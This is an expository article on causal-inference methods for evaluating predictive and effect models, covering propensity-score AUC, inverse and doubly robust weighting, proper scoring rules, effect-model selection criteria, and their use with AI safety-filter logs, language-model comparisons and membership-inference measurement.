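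Meijerink and colleagues list five conditions that together are sufficient for a valid estimate. The first three are consistency, overlap and a correctly specified model. The fourth, transportability, requires that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk under the standard treatment in the old and new periods. The fifth requires that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, selection for the new treatment is unrelated to this risk. The last two could fail in the proton example. If doctors became better at planning photon doses after 2017, the old model predicts too much harm under photon therapy and exaggerates the benefit of protons. If doctors selected patients whose cancer had spread further, and the model lacks that information, it predicts too little harm and understates the benefit.

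Data from the new period can test part of this. In the Dutch setting behind the example, 207 patients still received photon therapy after protons became available, and comparing their outcomes with the old model's predictions would reveal a general shift over time. It would not show whether the model is right for the 93 patients whom doctors selected for protons, because nobody observed them under photon therapy. A developer who turns on a filter only for risky requests and uses older logs for the comparison has the same problem. Requests that still run without the filter can show whether the model is out of date, but not whether it is right for the risky requests the filter acts on.

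## Assignment models: AUC for who was treated, and the bias that remains

Analysts can model who received the treatment, rather than the outcome, and use the predicted probabilities to make the treated and untreated groups comparable. The AUC and Brier score of this assignment model measure how well it predicts treatment, but a model can predict treatment very well without removing any bias from the estimated effect.

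### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose again that the filter does nothing and severe prompts were rarer among the filtered conversations, but that the evaluator's log now records severity. Of 1,200 conversations, 600 ran with the filter (100 severe, 500 mild) and 600 without it (300 severe, 300 mild). The propensity score e(x), the chance of getting the filter, was therefore 100/400 = 0.25 for severe prompts and 500/800 = 0.625 for mild ones.

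Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) weights each treated case by 1/e(x) and each untreated case by 1/(1 − e(x)), then compares the weighted average outcomes. With the filter, each severe conversation gets a weight of 4 and each mild one 1.6, so the 100 severe and 500 mild conversations count as 400 and 800. Without the filter, the weights are 1.33 and 2.67, so the 300 severe and 300 mild conversations also count as 400 and 800. Both groups then have the same mix of prompts as the whole log and a harm rate of 0.40. The estimated effect is zero, which is correct, whereas the unweighted comparison gave −0.20.

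This assignment model has the right probabilities and removes all the bias, yet its AUC is only 0.67. If the developer had assigned the filter by coin toss, the correct assignment model would have an AUC of 0.50.

Now suppose the log also records which of two data centres handled each conversation. The centres receive the same number and mix of prompts and have no influence on harm. The filter ran on 45% of severe and 95% of mild prompts in one centre, and on 5% and 30% in the other. The overall chance that the filter ran is still 0.25 for severe prompts and 0.625 for mild ones. The table compares five assignment models for this log.

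| Information the model uses | AUC | Brier score | Estimated effect (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.20 |
| Data centre | 0.78 | 0.170 | −0.29 |
| Severity | 0.67 | 0.219 | 0 |
| Severity and data centre | 0.87 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Memorised list of who got the filter | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |

A model that predicts filtering from the data centre has a better AUC and Brier score than one that uses severity, but weighting by data centre gives a worse estimate than not weighting at all. Within one data centre, severity explains more of the remaining variation in which conversations were filtered, so the bias grows, which statisticians call bias amplification.

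Using both severity and the data centre gives an unbiased estimate, but some weights rise to 20, and the evaluator needs almost three times as many conversations to match the precision of using severity alone. The memorised list gives every filtered conversation a probability of 1 and every other conversation a probability of 0, so all its weights are 1 and weighting does not change the estimate. Scoring the models on new conversations would reveal the memorisation, but the data centre model would still score better than the severity model.

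### The debate over the c-statistic

Epidemiologists call AUC the c-statistic and have long warned against using it to choose propensity models. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* explains that the aim is to balance confounders, so the best model is not the one that best predicts the treatment. It recommends including variables that affect the outcome, even if they do not affect the treatment, because chance differences in them between the groups distort the comparison. Variables that affect only the treatment, like the data centre, should be left out because they can make the estimate noisier. *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, a paper on screening drugs for side effects, also strongly advises against including such variables.

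Choosing variables by how well they predict treatment can also leave out important ones. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* warns that stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to their predictive value, may miss a confounder that is weakly related to treatment but strongly related to the outcome. For similar reasons, *Evaluation of the Propensity score methods for estimating marginal odds ratios* argues against selecting variables by goodness of fit, even in small samples where some selection may be necessary.

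Not everyone agrees that the outcome should guide the choice of variables. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* describes an older approach, advocated by the statistician Donald Rubin, that includes only predictors of treatment. Analysts can then build the assignment model without looking at the outcomes, which prevents them from adjusting it until the effect looks right. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* partly addresses this concern by advising analysts to choose variables using knowledge of what causes the outcome rather than correlations in the data.

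A high AUC does not prove that a model contains the wrong variables, either. *Utility of automated data-adaptive propensity score method for confounding by indication* compares six propensity models for patients who had a stent or surgery for a narrowed carotid artery. Their AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. The models that included surgical risk all reached at least 0.94, and none of the others exceeded 0.80. Surgical risk probably affects both the choice of treatment and the patient's outcome, so dropping it to lower the AUC would leave confounding in the estimate. Keeping it shows that few patients in one group resemble those in the other.

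AUC is more useful here for describing the two groups than for grading the model. *Propensity score to detect baseline imbalance in cluster randomized trials* uses it to check whether the groups in a randomised trial differ at the start, and a value near 0.5 suggests that they are similar. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) recommends evaluating the model by its calibration and treating AUC as descriptive, since a value of 1 suggests a lack of overlap between the groups.

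Calibration matters because the weights depend on the values of the probabilities. Squaring both probabilities in the severity model would leave its AUC at 0.67, but the weights for filtered conversations would become 16 and 2.56. Severe prompts would then make up 56% of the weighted filtered group instead of a third, and the harmless filter would appear to increase the harm rate by 0.10.

### Doubly robust estimation

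IPW depends entirely on the assignment model. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) combines it with an outcome model f(x, a). To estimate the average outcome with treatment, the analyst computes

average of [f(x, 1) + (A/ê(x)) × (Y − f(x, 1))],

where ê(x) is the estimated propensity score and A is 1 for treated cases and 0 for others. The first term is the predicted outcome for every case. The second uses the treated cases, with their usual weights, to correct the average error of those predictions. The analyst does the same for the untreated outcome and subtracts.

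In the evaluator's log, Model A predicted a harm rate of 0.30 with the filter and 0.50 without it, implying an effect of −0.20. The actual rates, weighted by severity, are both 0.40. The assignment model therefore corrects the outcome model's error by adding 0.10 to the rate with the filter and subtracting 0.10 from the rate without it, which makes the estimated effect zero.

The estimate is also right when the outcome model is correct and the weights are wrong. An outcome model that correctly predicts 0.8 for severe prompts and 0.2 for mild ones has errors that average zero for each kind of prompt, so any weights based on severity give a correction of zero. AIPW is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be correct.

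The bias in the treated average shows how the two models' errors interact. With IPW it is the average of

(e/ê − 1) × μ₁,

where μ₁ is the true expected outcome with treatment. With AIPW it is the average of

(e/ê − 1) × (μ₁ − f).

If the weights are 10% too high and the outcome model's predictions are 0.05 too low, the AIPW bias is only 0.005. So how much bias a bad assignment model causes depends on where the outcome model is wrong, which no score for the assignment model can measure.

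Das, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies*, simulated treatments that depended on nine characteristics and estimated the propensity scores with logistic regression and with machine-learning methods such as random forests. IPW was highly sensitive to errors in the propensity model and to the unstable scores that flexible methods produced. AIPW gave stable estimates in most settings, but errors in both its propensity model and its outcome model can still combine into a large bias.

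Targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE), another doubly robust method, adjusts the outcome predictions before subtracting them. It fits a small regression to the observed outcomes to estimate how much to shift each prediction, in proportion to 1/ê(x) for the treated outcome or 1/(1 − ê(x)) for the untreated one.

Analysts usually combine these methods with cross-fitting, which prevents memorisation from affecting the estimate. They divide the cases into, say, five parts, train both models on four and predict for the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every case gets predictions from models that weren't trained on it.

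### Near-perfect AUC with the worst propensity scores

In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested whether strong predictors make good assignment and outcome models. Their main candidate was TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. They compared it with Mitra, a similar network, and with ordinary regression, random forests, the highly adaptive lasso (a flexible regression method) and three ensembles that combine several algorithms.

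Their first simulation had four confounders, a true effect of 6, and 200 datasets at each of three sizes (200, 1,200 and 5,000 cases). In the simple version, the learners' inputs were the confounders themselves, and ordinary regression had the correct form. In the complex version, the inputs were nonlinear transformations of the confounders. The table shows TMLE results with cross-fitting at 1,200 cases. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect, so it should be close to 95%.

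| Learner | Bias, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 3.2% | 94% |
| Most flexible ensemble | 1.2% | 12.2% | 69% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 18.9% | 47% |
| Ordinary regression | 0.9% | 30.2% | 5% |

At 5,000 cases in the complex version, TabPFN's bias fell below 2%, while the ensembles still had 8–10%.

The second simulation used the real characteristics from the ACIC 2016 collection. Weckstein and colleagues generated treatments and outcomes in 44 ways, with 50 datasets of 1,000 cases for each. They estimated the average effect in the 35 settings with full overlap. With cross-fitting and TMLE, TabPFN had an average bias of 0.8%, compared with 1.6% for the next best learner. It also had the smallest typical error in all 35 settings.

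These results support using the better predictor, although TabPFN's advantage came mainly from predicting outcomes. In the second simulation, subtracting its cross-fitted outcome predictions gave a bias of about 1%, while IPW, which uses only the assignment model, gave 7%. The recorded characteristics in the simulations were also enough by design to remove confounding, which an evaluator with a real log cannot assume.

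Without cross-fitting, TabPFN memorised who was treated. In the second simulation, its assignment model had an average AUC of about 1, even though treatment depended only weakly on the characteristics. Its propensity scores were the least accurate of any learner's, with a root mean squared error of 0.377 against the true probabilities, compared with 0.076 to 0.141 for the others. If a case has an even chance of treatment, a prediction close to 0 or 1 is wrong by almost 0.5, yet it raises the AUC if it matches whether the case happened to be treated.

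The effect on the final estimate depended on the method. AIPW had 0.84% bias and 85% coverage, while TMLE had 2.68% bias and 58% coverage. For the average effect among the treated, bias was 0.89% with AIPW and 6.65% with TMLE. Weckstein and colleagues attribute AIPW's better result to TabPFN's strong outcome model, which left little error for the bad weights to multiply.

Extreme values of 1/ê(x) in the adjustment step appear to have made TMLE's estimates worse, and its formula suggests how. A regression estimates the adjustment for the treated outcome from treated cases, whose memorised propensity scores are close to 1. TMLE then applies the adjustment to every case, including untreated ones with scores close to 0. Weckstein and colleagues set a minimum score of 0.025, but 1/ê(x) could still reach 40 and multiply a small error in the adjustment by 40.

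AIPW is sometimes more fragile than TMLE. In the simple version of the first simulation, with 200 cases and no cross-fitting, AIPW with TabPFN had a bias of 13.1%, while TMLE with TabPFN had a bias of 1.5%. TabPFN had memorised treatments there too. At this sample size, its assignment models had AUCs of 0.95–0.97 on the data they had seen and 0.70–0.72 on held-out data. An evaluator who measures AUC on held-out cases would notice the problem. Cross-fitting fixed the problem in both simulations, and in the second it made TabPFN the best learner again.

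### Balance as an alternative check

Since the weights are supposed to balance the groups, analysts often check balance directly by comparing the weighted average of each characteristic in the two groups and dividing the difference by the characteristic's standard deviation. Weckstein and colleagues did this in the complex version of their first simulation, where they knew both the original confounders and the transformed ones that the learners used. Ranking the learners by balance on the original confounders gave nearly the same order as ranking them by bias, but balance on the transformed ones was a weak guide to bias. Ordinary regression balanced the transformed characteristics well but left the original confounders unbalanced, and its effect estimate was badly biased.

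Two groups can have equal averages but different distributions. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) points out that the true inverse propensity weights are the only weights that balance the average of every bounded function of the characteristics. An analyst who checks a few averages tests only a few of those functions. In an AI log, two groups of prompts could have the same average length even though one contains both very short and very long prompts, and only the very long ones are dangerous.

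Analysts can make the balance check more relevant by considering how the characteristics relate to the outcome. *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies* (2025) notes that imbalance in a characteristic causes confounding bias only if the characteristic is related to the outcome. It describes checking balance in the prognostic score, which predicts the outcome from the characteristics, as an effective way to judge propensity models. In the evaluator's log, this check would show that the data centre model leaves severity unbalanced.

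### A scoring rule derived from the error in the effect

Plaud and colleagues still choose an assignment model by a predictive score, but they derive the score from IPW's error. The Brier score penalizes equal errors in probability equally, whereas IPW is far more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Suppose one case has a true treatment probability of 0.02 and the model predicts 0.01, while another has a true probability of 0.50 and the model predicts 0.51. Each error adds 0.0001 to the Brier score. But if both cases are treated, the first case's weight doubles from 50 to 100, while the second's falls only from 2 to 1.96.

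Plaud and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mean squared error of the IPW estimate. Apart from constants, it is the average of a bias term and a variance term. For a true probability p and a prediction q, the bias term is

(p/q − 1)² + ((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1)²

and the variance term is

p(1/q − 1/p)² + (1 − p)(1/(1 − q) − 1/(1 − p))².

| | True 0.02, predicted 0.01 | True 0.50, predicted 0.51 |
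|---|---|---|
| Added to the Brier score | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Added to the expected log-loss | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |
| Bias term | 1.0 | 0.0008 |
| Variance term | 50 | 0.0016 |

The first error counts about 20 times as much as the second in log-loss, but about 21,000 times as much in the bound.

To turn the bound into a scoring rule, Plaud and colleagues use the fact that every strictly proper rule has a weight function, which says how steeply the penalty grows as a prediction moves away from the true probability p. The Brier score's weight is constant, and log-loss has a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)). Differentiating the two terms of the bound twice gives

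w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³.

This equals 48 at p = 0.50 and about 255,000 at p = 0.02. Only one strictly proper rule has this weight function, apart from constants. The rule matches the bound only locally, so it may be a poor approximation for predictions far from the truth.

Training a model on this rule also requires changing the final step, which turns the network's output into a probability. With the usual step, the updates became enormous and training failed. Plaud and colleagues derived a replacement that approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly. It turns an output of 10 into a probability of about 0.7, compared with 0.99995 for the usual step. The model therefore rarely produces extreme weights.

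Their most dramatic result comes from the Kang–Schafer benchmark, which has weak overlap and hides the true form of the confounders. The true effect is 10. With a linear assignment model and IPW, the new rule reduced the root mean squared error from 66.90 under ordinary log-loss to 2.68. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduced the log-loss error to 8.12, so much of the original error came from a few enormous weights. With the same correction, the new rule gave 1.95.

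The results on easier data were mixed. In the IHDP benchmark, based on a study of home visits to infants, the new rule reduced the IPW error from 0.51 to 0.34 but increased the AIPW error from 0.19 to 0.22. In the Jobs benchmark, based on a study of job training, it reduced the IPW error from 0.46 to 0.03, but discarding cases with extreme propensity scores gave an error of 0.02.

Plaud and colleagues also compared the new rule with log-loss on the 32 simulated settings of the ACIC 2017 challenge, using three effect estimators in each. The new rule gave smaller errors in 95 of the 96 combinations of setting and estimator with a neural network, and in 62 with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The gains were larger when more cases had extreme treatment probabilities. But XGBoost did better than the neural network in nearly all settings, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much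 as the choice of score.

The new rule still doesn't use the outcome, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two data centres. It gives the data centre model an expected score of −5.4 and the severity model −3.7. Lower is better, so the rule, like the Brier score, picks the data centre model, which makes the estimate worse. The bound has to hold for any relation between characteristics and outcome, so the rule can't take into account that data centres don't affect harm.

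### Comparing language models from usage logs

Developers often compare language models using logs in which users chose the model and then rated its answers. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of readers who like concise summaries, who may pick a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries more favourably than other readers would. If the log doesn't record this preference, no assignment model built from the log can correct for the resulting bias, however well it predicts which model each user chose.

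Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with both a small experiment, which assigns models to users at random, and a replay, in which the developer runs each candidate model on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the replay together identify the average rating each model would get. The replay supplies the answers each model would give. The experiment shows how users in general rate a given answer to a given prompt, because random assignment breaks the link between users' tastes and the answers they see. Averaging these ratings over a model's replayed answers gives the average rating it would get. The log isn't needed for this, but it can make the estimates less noisy.

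The proof requires that the replay reproduce what the model would have answered in real use. This assumption is reasonable for single answers if the log stores everything the model received. It generally fails for longer conversations, where the user's tastes shape later prompts.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six methods of combining the sources, using summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. The summaries and the language-model ratings of them were real, but the users' choices were simulated. Each method recommended a model for each held-out article. Regret is the difference in value between the best model and the recommended one, and excess regret is a method's regret minus that of the best method in the same setting. The table shows four of the methods. Its last column covers fewer settings and gives the error in each model's estimated average value.

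| Method | Excess regret | Error in average value |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the log and the experiment | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| Log only | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Experiment only | 8.8% | 0.084 |
| Experiment, with features learned from the log | 77.6% | 0.020 |

The method that estimated the average values best gave the worst recommendations of all six. An evaluator comparing models overall would therefore choose a different method from one picking a model for each article. The log-only method did fairly well despite its confounding, because the log had thousands of ratings while the experiment sometimes had only 20. With 2,000 log entries, its regret was 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment-only method with 20 ratings and 0.0121 with 200.

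Ranking scores were also misleading. A method that uses the experiment to correct a model trained on the log ranked the candidates best in all 48 settings, according to two ranking scores. It had the lowest regret in only 6 of them, because a few serious mistakes accounted for most of the regret.

Doubly robust estimation did not reliably help either. It reduced the log-only method's error in average value from 0.048 to 0.039, but it nearly doubled the experiment-only method's error, from 0.084 to 0.161. Its correction averages the prediction errors observed in the experiment, and this average is very noisy because each model has few ratings.

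A second test, on code patches for real software issues, gives some support to predictive scores. Jin and Syrgkanis varied how much users' ratings depended on whether a patch fixed the issue and how much on other qualities, such as its size. When only the other qualities mattered, features learned from the log explained 35% of the variation in ratings, and the method that used them was among the best. When ratings depended most on fixing the issue, the features explained only 8%, and the method fell behind. The predictive score was informative here because it measured how well the features predicted the value users would assign to each patch, which is what the evaluation was trying to estimate.

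### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Evaluators use these attacks to measure how much a model has memorised, which matters for privacy and copyright. A simple attack classifies a text as training data if the model predicts it well. Evaluators usually report the attack's AUC for separating training texts from other texts.

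*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats memorisation as a causal effect. The treatment is including a text in the training data, and the outcome is the attack's score for that text. If the evaluator can retrain the model many times and randomly choose whether to include each text, the ordinary AUC is exactly the right causal quantity. Randomising many texts within a single training run takes less compute. The texts then influence one another's scores through the shared model, but Even and colleagues prove that the resulting error is small if no single text changes the model much.

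Outside evaluators usually can't control the training, so they often compare texts published before the model's training cutoff with texts published afterwards. These differ in topic and style. Suppose an attack gives every formal text the same high score and every informal text the same low score. If 90% of the training texts and 10% of the later texts are formal, the attack has an AUC of 0.90, even though training on a text has no effect on its score.

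To correct for such differences, Even and colleagues train a classifier to predict from a text's content whether it belongs to the training group. The classifier is an assignment model, and its prediction π is a propensity score. They weight each outside text by π/(1 − π) so that the outside group resembles the training group. In the example, the weight is 9 for formal texts and 1/9 for informal ones. The weighted outside group is 90% formal, like the training group, and the AUC falls to 0.50.

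They tested the correction where they could also measure the right answer. They fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. Comparing these with titles from the second Trump administration gave an AUC above 0.95. Weighting lowered it to about 0.6, close to the AUC for a comparison with Biden titles randomly held out of training. In a test with an image classifier, they made most training images clean and most outside images noisy. The AUC was 0.72 before weighting and 0.63 after, compared with 0.65 for outside images with the same mix of clean and noisy images as the training set.

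Even and colleagues also applied the method to a larger model, Pythia-12b, and six collections of text. For scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed Central and code from GitHub, training texts were easy to distinguish from outside texts by their content, and the correction removed most of the apparent memorisation. This agrees with earlier work on such attacks, but they had no randomised comparison to confirm the corrected values. The correction is also least reliable for collections like these, because an outside text with a π of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a few texts can dominate the result. If the classifier separated the two groups perfectly, no outside text would be comparable to a training text.

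## Effect models: choosing by a proxy for the unseen effect

An effect model estimates a treatment's effect for each kind of case. A developer with a costly mitigation might use one to apply the mitigation only to the prompts where it prevents the most harm. Evaluators can score an outcome model against recorded outcomes and an assignment model against recorded treatments, but they have no recorded effects to score an effect model against.

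Some effect models are built from outcome models. A T-learner fits one outcome model to treated cases and another to untreated ones, then subtracts their predictions. An S-learner does the same with a single model that takes the treatment as an input. Others never predict an outcome. The R-learner finds the effect function with the lowest R-risk, and the DR-learner fits the effect to a constructed label, the doubly robust pseudo-outcome derived below.

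### Criteria that need no label

*In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) sorts the criteria for choosing an effect model into three classes. Outcome error is the usual error in predicting recorded outcomes. It needs no auxiliary models, but it can't score candidates that predict only effects. A plug-in criterion fits a new effect model to the validation data and measures how far each candidate's estimates are from that model's. A pseudo-outcome criterion computes a number from each case's recorded data and uses it as the label. This number averages to the true effect among similar cases. People who target advertisements often use a fourth class, ranking measures, which test only whether a model ranks the cases that benefit most at the top.

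The simplest pseudo-outcome, which Doutreligne and Varoquaux also tested, is the weighted outcome, equal to Y/e(x) for a treated case and −Y/(1 − e(x)) for an untreated one. It is very noisy because each value is the whole outcome multiplied by a weight.

The doubly robust pseudo-outcome starts from an outcome model f and weights only its errors:

Ỹ = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) + (A/ê(x)) (Y − f(x, 1)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − ê(x))) (Y − f(x, 0)).

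Averaging Ỹ over all cases gives the AIPW estimate, but here we use each case's value separately. As with AIPW, the average of Ỹ among similar cases is the true effect if either the assignment model or the outcome model is right. A candidate's mean squared distance from Ỹ is then its mean squared error in estimating the effect, plus noise that is the same for every candidate.

In the randomised experiment with Models P and Q, the true effect is −0.10 for every prompt, but Model P predicts the same harm rate with and without the mitigation (0.15 for low-risk prompts, 0.85 for high-risk ones). A plug-in criterion built on P would therefore give a perfect score to any candidate that predicts no effect for every prompt.

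Now suppose the evaluator uses P as f in the pseudo-outcome, with the known treatment probability of 0.5. A low-risk conversation with the mitigation gets a Ỹ of 1.7 if it ends in harm and −0.3 if it does not. Without the mitigation the values are −1.7 and 0.3. The averages are

with the mitigation: 0.1 × 1.7 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.10
without it: 0.2 × (−1.7) + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.10

High-risk prompts give the same average. The label is right on average even though the model used to construct it misses the effect completely. A candidate that predicts −0.10 beats one that predicts 0 by 0.01 in expected score, which equals the difference in their effect errors. This gap reaches two standard errors at about 800 conversations, the same number as for the R-risk, because the doubly robust score is four times the R-risk when the chance of treatment is even.

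### Qini and AUTOC

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define the main ranking measures from one curve, TOC(u). TOC(u) is the average effect in the fraction u of cases that the model ranks highest for treatment, minus the average effect in the whole population, where larger effects are better. If the mitigation prevents harm in 25% of the top fifth of prompts and in 10% of all prompts, TOC(0.2) is 0.15.

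AUTOC is the area under this curve, the integral of TOC(u) from 0 to 1. The Qini coefficient is the integral of u × TOC(u), so it gives less weight to the very top of the ranking. Both are weighted averages of individual effects. A case at fraction t from the top has a weight of −ln t − 1 in AUTOC and ½ − t in Qini. A case 1% from the top therefore has a weight of 3.6 in AUTOC and 0.49 in Qini, while the last case has weights of −1 and −0.5. This makes AUTOC suitable for a mitigation that can run on only a few prompts, and Qini suitable for an evaluator who cares equally about both ends of the ranking. Nobody observes individual effects, so analysts substitute pseudo-outcomes for them.

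Like AUC, these measures don't depend on the overall level of the estimates. Yu and Sun (2024) point out in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* that adding 1 to every estimated effect leaves the Qini unchanged. In the experiment above, every prompt benefits equally, so every ranking has an expected Qini and AUTOC of zero, and neither measure can distinguish P from Q.

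One advantage of ignoring levels is that a ranking measure can also grade a model that only predicts risk. Yadlowsky and colleagues explain that treating the highest-risk cases first can work well when benefit rises with risk, and that there is often much more data for predicting risk than for estimating effects. A good risk predictor may therefore prioritise cases better than a poorly estimated effect model, but it will do badly if the riskiest cases are beyond help.

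### Four benchmarks

Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects*, ran 16 simulations 100 times each. Each run used 1,000 cases for each of training, selection and testing. The candidates were S-, T- and R-learners built from boosted trees or penalised linear regression. Treatment was randomised in eight simulations. The other eight used the same outcome functions but made treatment depend on the characteristics. The table gives the effect error of the model that each criterion selected.

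| Outcome functions | Randomised: squared error | Randomised: R-risk | Not randomised: squared error | Not randomised: R-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 0.290 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 1.986 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.035 | 0.797 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 0.212 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.963 | 0.786 | 1.277 | 1.169 |
| 7 | 2.970 | 2.794 | 3.900 | 3.923 |
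| 8 | 1.738 | 0.736 | 2.495 | 1.539 |

With randomisation, the R-risk selected a better model than squared error did in six of eight settings, and in one of them squared error's choice had more than 20 times the effect error. Without randomisation, each criterion selected the better model in four settings. Where the R-risk selected the worse model, the difference was usually small, but with the third set of functions its choice had about 100 times the effect error of squared error's choice. Since the figures are averages over 100 runs, a few very bad choices could account for this. The difference mattered little for decisions. If each case was treated whenever its estimated effect was positive, the average outcome was 1.983 with the R-risk's choice and 1.993 with squared error's. Squared error also did much better than choosing a model at random in all 16 simulations, so it carried information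 about the effect.

Curth and van der Schaar built simulations with a complicated baseline outcome and a simpler effect to learn when each criterion fails. They varied the number of characteristics that changed the effect, whether treatment was randomised, and whether the algorithms received the characteristics in a convenient form. The ten candidates combined five strategies with either boosted trees or linear regression. No criterion was best in every setting. Pseudo-outcome criteria did best overall, and the R-risk, which they count among these, often came closest to always picking the best candidate. Plug-in criteria generally did worst.

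They also tested why outcome error performed worse. Weighting it by the propensity score made no difference, so the mismatch between treated and untreated cases was not the reason. Its inability to score candidates that predict only effects was not the reason either. When they removed those candidates from the pool, the pseudo-outcome criteria still selected better effect models in some randomised settings, and these models were worse at predicting outcomes. Selecting for prediction and selecting for the effect therefore favoured different models even without confounding.

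Their other main finding was what they call congeniality bias. When a criterion missed the best candidate, they recorded what it chose instead. Plug-in criteria tended to choose candidates built by their own strategy, most clearly for S-learners. Nearly all criteria also favoured candidates that used their own algorithm, whether trees or linear regression. The bias towards a shared strategy was weaker for pseudo-outcome criteria. An evaluator whose criterion shares a strategy or algorithm with one of the candidates should therefore not assume that candidate is best just because the criterion chose it.

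Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, testing 34 criteria for choosing among 415 candidates on 78 datasets. Seventy-five of the datasets came from ACIC 2016. Generative models produced the other three, imitating real data on job training (the two LaLonde datasets) and twin births. An automated search tuned the auxiliary models inside every criterion. The table shows the average excess error of the selected model for six of the criteria.

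| Criterion | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner plug-in | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| S-learner plug-in | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Doubly robust pseudo-outcome | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Weighted outcome only | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| R-risk | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |
| Qini | 132% | 287% | 57% | 2 billion % |

The R-risk's 400% on ACIC 2016 is far higher than the 0.1% that Doutreligne and Varoquaux found on the same collection. Their candidates were 18 versions of one algorithm, whereas this pool contained seven types of effect model with many settings, which leaves far more room for a bad choice. Their figure is also a quantile, which a minority of very bad selections barely affects, while the 400% is an average, which those selections can raise a lot. How well a criterion works with one pool of candidates therefore seems to be a poor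 guide to how well it will work with another.

The T-learner plug-in did as well as the doubly robust criterion, contrary to Curth and van der Schaar's conclusion about plug-ins. Mahajan and colleagues credit the tuning of the plug-in's outcome models, which came from a search for the best predictors. Ordinary predictive scores therefore helped choose the effect model, but only indirectly. The candidates' own outcome models came from the same kind of search, so some of the plug-in's success may be due to congeniality, the tendency of a criterion to favor candidates built like itself. The comparison did not include plain outcome error as a criterion.

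Choosing in two stages also helped. Mahajan and colleagues first picked the best candidate within each type, using a criterion matched to that type, and then chose among the finalists. This improved the result in about 29% of combinations of dataset and criterion and never made it significantly worse. On Twins, it cut the Qini's excess error to 24%, presumably because the first stage had already removed the candidates whose levels were far off, an error that a ranking measure can't detect.

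The usefulness of ranking measures also depends on the type of outcome and on how the evaluator will use the model. Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, compared 12 estimators on 25 datasets. On IHDP, which has a continuous outcome, Li measured the rank correlation between Qini and the accuracy of the estimated effects. The correlation averaged 0.07 over 100 simulated versions of the dataset, and Qini ranked pairs of models correctly 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A related measure, the area under the uplift curve (AUUC), had a correlation of 0.56. But on two other families of datasets with continuous outcomes, Qini's correlations were 0.48 and 0.39, about the same as AUUC's. Li ruled out extreme outcomes as the cause and found no property of the data that reliably predicts where Qini will fail.

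With 0/1 outcomes, the ranking measures agreed with one another but could still choose the wrong model for the decision. In the Jobs data, the rule was to treat everyone whose estimated effect was zero or higher. Under this rule, models chosen by Qini or AUUC did no better than models chosen at random, and their risk was 14–15% higher than that of models Li chose by the rule's estimated risk. The rule depends on where zero falls, which a ranking does not determine in any dataset. Setting the cutoff from data instead of fixing it at zero removed 81% of the loss from selecting by Qini. When the task was to treat a fixed share of people, the ranking measures worked well. The size of the loss in the Jobs data is uncertain because the result comes from ten re-splits of a single sample.

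### The circularity objection

A good proxy for the effect seems to require a good estimate of the effect, and an evaluator who had one would not need to choose a model. Curth and van der Schaar raise this problem about plug-ins, since any effect model could serve as the plug-in and someone has to choose which one. Yu and Sun compare this to a player who is also the referee.

The objection is largely right for plug-ins, because the proxy's error directly affects the score, as it did with Model P. A pseudo-outcome only has to be right on average. In the example its values were −1.7, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.7, so a single value is useless as an estimate of a −0.10 effect on one conversation. But 800 such values were enough to compare two candidates. Choosing between given models is easier than estimating the effect for every case.

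Part of the unknown also drops out of the comparison. For two candidates τ̂₁ and τ̂₂, the difference in effect error is

E[(τ̂₁ − τ)²] − E[(τ̂₂ − τ)²] = E[τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)τ].

The squared true effect cancels, and the remaining terms depend on τ only for prompts where the candidates' estimates differ. Even large proxy errors on the other prompts therefore don't affect which candidate is chosen.

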